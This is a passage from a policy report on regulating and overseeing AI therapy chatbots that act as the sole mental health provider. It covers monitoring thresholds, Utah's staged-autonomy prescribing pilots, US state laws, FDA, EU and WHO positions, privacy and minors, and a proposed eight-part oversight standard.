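Conversations can look fine while users get worse, so the operator should also ask users about their symptoms at the start and again after eight weeks, and phone some of those who don't answer. If it gets results for 400 users a month and the trial found that 5% get clearly worse, it should expect 20 such users in an average month. Even if the rate stayed at 5%, chance would push the count to 29 or more in about one month in thirty, so 29 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the rate rose to 8%, the count would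 reach 29 in about three months out of four.

The operator should report serious events to an outside body within days, rather than wait for a monthly count. These events include a suicide attempt, dangerous medical advice, a leak of messages or an unanswered alert. Liu and Liu also recommend incident reports and independent safety evaluations, though they acknowledge that parts of their framework have not been tested in practice.

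Updates are a particular problem because the operator may not control them. If a company rents its model from another, the model's maker may change or retire it. According to the law firm Katten (2026), US regulators are considering whether manufacturers should monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a way to compare versions of a wellness chatbot, in which people score from 0 to 5 how well its replies use cognitive behavioural therapy techniques.

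To reliably detect a rise in poor conversations from 5% to 8% between versions, reviewers would have to read about 1,050 conversations from each, which would take the team of two almost two months. The operator should therefore run automated crisis tests before any update and release the update to a small group first. The operator's contract should also fix the model version and require notice of changes.

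If a test or an incident reveals a serious fault, someone has to be able to stop the tool at once, without asking the company. But suspending the only provider leaves all its users without care, including those it was helping. The operator should decide in advance what users will get instead, such as the previous version of the tool, or recorded exercises and a phone line answered by a trained person. If the fault affects only one language, the operator can suspend the tool in that language alone.

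### Widening autonomy in stages

Regulators could also give the tool more independence gradually. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, describe three stages, using an analogy with cars that first assist the driver, then do most of the driving under supervision, and finally drive themselves. Their example is a treatment for insomnia:

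- **Assistive:** the AI collects a patient's sleep diary before an ordinary session.
- **Collaborative:** it summarises the diary and drafts a new sleep schedule, which the therapist checks and adapts.
- **Fully autonomous:** it delivers the whole course, and no therapist reviews it first.

Stade and colleagues expect structured treatments like this one to reach the last stage sooner than more open-ended therapy. They doubt that full autonomy is appropriate in the short or medium term, because an AI might miss suicide risk or misjudge a complicated case, and because it is unclear who would be liable. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) propose five levels. They call the highest, a system that could treat almost anyone, "purely hypothetical with current technology", and add that a system could deliver therapy faithfully and still be less effective than a therapist.

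Many people have gone straight to the last stage on their own. Schuster and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine, in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had used a language model for psychological support.

Utah has tried giving an AI autonomy in prescribing in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the agency in charge of a field to adjust a rule for one AI product, for a limited and supervised period (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In a pilot that began in autumn 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial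 prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

In another pilot, closer to mental health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows an AI from the company Legion to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines, including common antidepressants. The AI cannot start a medicine or change a dose, and it passes the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, or if the patient asks. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, and then a random sample each month.

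These thresholds are less strict than they look. Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, even though the true rate could be nearly 4%. It can pass the second with nine in 1,000, when the true rate could be about 1.6%. Nolla's first stage is smaller still, and even 100 prescriptions without an error would be compatible with an error rate of 3%. A third Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, moves on to reviewing about 10% of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A fixed percentage is a poor rule because it yields too few reviews to reveal much when volume is low (20 of 200 renewals) and more than necessary when volume is high (10,000 of 100,000).

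Therapy is harder to introduce in stages than prescribing. A physician can check a prescription in minutes, but a chatbot sends hundreds of replies to each user. If a person had to approve every reply, the service would in effect become slow counselling by text. It makes more sense to limit the number of users. The two reviewers could read every conversation of the first 300 users within a day or so. They could read 30% of conversations with 1,000 users, and 3% with 10,000. The programme would grow only if the error rate, the symptom scores and the response to alerts were all acceptable. A district without therapists could do this, because the reviewers can work elsewhere.

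### State laws in the United States

The most detailed laws on AI therapy come from US states. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) distinguishes laws that reserve psychotherapy for licensed professionals from laws that treat chatbots as consumer products. The table also draws on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and, for California, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (Orrick, 2026).

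| State | Start date | Main rule | Maximum penalty, where reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | May 2025 | Allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI; no sale of identifiable health data | $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI that delivers mental health care | $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with strict limits on their use of AI | $10,000 per violation |
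| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must disclose that they are AI and refer users at risk of suicide | $15,000 per day |
| California | January 2026 | AI companions must disclose that they are AI, with crisis procedures and protections for minors | |
| Vermont | June 2026 | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may present an AI as a qualified mental health professional | |
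| Maine | July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Bans AI therapy chatbots and limits clinicians' use of AI | |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy | |

Lopopolo (2026) notes in *U.S. states are all over the map* that a product that is legal in one state can expose its maker to criminal charges in another. These laws may also change, because a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. Aldhalimi warns that rules on safety procedures could be among its targets.

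Neither kind of law ensures that a tool works. Utah gives companies some protection from liability if they adopt certain safety measures, but the measures are effectively voluntary, and Aldhalimi notes that the law does not define how much clinicians must contribute. The Illinois ban makes no exception for tools that federal regulators have approved. It can therefore remove tools built for treatment, while people in Illinois can still talk about their depression with a general chatbot not sold as therapy.

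### The FDA, the EU and WHO

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to treat an illness as a medical device. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI. One company, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI, as part of a pilot that lets companies collect data before authorisation. General chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's authority.

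In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA paper's approach would rank devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do. An AI that treats depression as the only provider would presumably rank high on both. The FDA is also considering competency tests modelled on how doctors train and qualify, followed after release by repeated tests and clinician review of samples. This resembles the apprenticeship of lay counsellors.

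The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past. The trade-off would suit low-resource settings only if the monitoring happened, and a country with no money for reviewers would accept the added uncertainty and get no monitoring in return.

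In the European Union, software intended to treat depression also counts as a medical device. The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human supervision, for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties for medical devices until August 2028. Makers of chatbots that claim only to improve wellbeing have far fewer obligations, chiefly to tell users they are talking to an AI.

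WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (March 2026) makes three recommendations, which came from a workshop of more than 30 experts. They are not a formal guideline and do not set a standard for AI therapy. Governments should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, even when the tool was not made for mental health. They should also monitor its effects, including long-term ones such as emotional dependence. Developers should design mental health tools with experts and people who have been mentally ill. One participant, Caroline Figueroa, called for agreement on crisis referral and accountability, which a sole provider needs most.

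### Rules in India, China, Africa and Brazil

India's 2020 Telemedicine Practice Guidelines allow AI platforms to help a doctor, but not to counsel patients or prescribe medicine themselves. The guidelines cover medical practice, so it is less clear whether they apply to an app marketed as a wellness tool. If they do, India forbids using AI as the only provider, which might be the most helpful arrangement in its villages, while millions of Indians use general chatbots.

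China regulates generative AI mainly by making providers responsible for content and security. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The rules would require providers to have a person take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. These requirements are close to the escalation standard.

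Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil all have general data protection laws that treat health information as sensitive. These laws limit what an operator may do with users' messages, but they don't cover whether a chatbot may treat depression or how well it must work. An operator also has to check each country's rules on medical software and on who may practise psychology, because these may forbid a chatbot even if they weren't written with chatbots in mind.

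### Do bans suit places without therapists?

One argument for copying the bans is that a small regulator can check whether a company sells AI therapy much more easily than whether the therapy works in six languages. A ban would also stop companies from using poor people to test products they could not sell at home, and it would keep up the pressure to train counsellors.

The case against them is that they assume a licensed professional is available, which is doubtful even in the United States. Utah estimates that up to 500,000 of its residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. In a district with five or six specialised workers for 500,000 people, requiring a licensed professional means almost nobody gets treatment. Some of those people will turn to general chatbots anyway, as in Ukraine, without a crisis plan, a trial or anyone checking the results.

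A strict licensing law could also restrict human helpers. The grandmothers of the Friendship Bench have no licence to provide therapy. Illinois exempts peer support, but that exemption probably does not cover the six sessions of problem-solving therapy they offer. If African health ministries had reserved psychological treatment for licensed professionals, many trials of lay counselling could not have taken place.

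The argument against copying the bans seems stronger, but it doesn't justify having no rules. Tennessee's ban on presenting an AI as a professional makes sense everywhere, because users lose nothing by it. Instead of a general ban, a poor country could require operators of AI therapy to hold a temporary licence with conditions like Utah's, including a cap on the number of users, monthly reports and full liability for harm. Regulators could share the work of assessing tools, as many already do when they rely on WHO's list of approved medicines. WHO is setting up a consortium of research centres to advise countries on AI in health, which could help with these assessments.

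### Privacy, consent and minors

When a phone is shared, the greatest threat to the user's privacy may be a relative, such as a husband or mother-in-law. The tool should have its own PIN, send reminders that do not mention mental health, and let users hide or delete their messages. A voice tool should ask whether the user is alone before it raises violence or suicide. The operator can keep its copy of messages that users delete from the phone, since reviewers may need it, but users should know that this copy exists and when the operator will delete it.

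Reviewing conversations intrudes on users' privacy. Software can remove names, but in a small district a reviewer may still recognise a neighbour from her story, so reviewers should come from outside the district. Liu and Liu note that users may take a chatbot's warmth as a sign that their messages are legally confidential. In the United States, the main health privacy law generally doesn't cover chatbots that companies offer directly to the public.

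Before the first session, the tool should tell the user that it is a machine and explain these limits on privacy, aloud if necessary. A question such as "Who might read what you write?" would show whether she has understood. Consent is weaker when there is no other care, because refusing means going without. The operator should therefore ask only for what the service needs. A user who doesn't want researchers to use her messages should still get treatment, though she may have to accept safety reviews.

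Minors need separate rules. They also need separate evidence, because the main trials of AI tools included only adults. India's 2023 data protection law, which the government is phasing in, requires verifiable parental consent for anyone under 18. Clinics and health professionals are exempt when they need to be to protect a child's health, but a chatbot company may not qualify. Requiring parental consent protects many children, but it shuts out a girl whose father beats her. In such cases, a health worker or teacher could perhaps consent instead, if the law allows it. Until a trial shows that a tool helps adolescents, its operator should not offer it to them as treatment, but the tool should still respond safely to those who lie about their age.

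### When the company closes or starts charging

Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. The closure shows that strict regulation can end a service as well as protect its users. Woebot users in a city could look for another app or a therapist, but people who had no other provider would have been left without care.

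An operator can prepare for the company closing the tool or raising its price. The contract can require at least three months' notice of either, guarantee that everyone who starts a course can finish it on the same terms, and let the ministry keep using the written and recorded exercises. The operator can also hold money in reserve. For 10,000 users at a dollar a month, three months of the tool cost $30,000. Three months of review and of someone on duty day and night add about $14,000. A ministry that can't set aside about $44,000 should probably start with fewer users.

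### An oversight standard

An AI tool that is the only provider should meet eight requirements. The numbers are for a programme with about 10,000 users.

| Requirement | What it means | How an outsider can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountable operator | One organisation in the country is legally responsible | Send a complaint and time the reply |
| Review of conversations | At least 1,200 random conversations a month, plus a targeted sample | Score some of them again |
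| Outcome tracking | Symptoms at the start and after eight weeks, including people who have stopped | Phone a random sample of users |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents go to an outside body within a week, with yearly totals made public | Compare the reports with alerts and complaints |
| Retesting | Every update passes crisis tests in every language before release | Compare the dates of updates and tests |
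| Power to suspend | A named person can stop the tool within an hour, and users get a substitute | Hold a practice suspension once a year |
| Independent audit | A yearly audit by someone the company neither chooses nor pays | Read the published report |
| Privacy and continuity | Consent that users understand, and three months of notice and funds | Interview users and inspect the contract and accounts |

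Oversight takes money from treatment. Reviewers cost 10 cents per user a month and the duty phone costs 37 cents, so a tool priced at a dollar per user a month costs about $1.47 with oversight, and a fixed budget reaches about a third fewer people. Oversight is worth the money if the tool would otherwise lose a third of its benefit, perhaps because a bad update went unnoticed for months, or if the checks prevent a few deaths. Nobody has measured either effect. Review costs less per user as programmes grow, and with 100,000 users, reviewing the same 1,200 conversations costs one cent per user a month.
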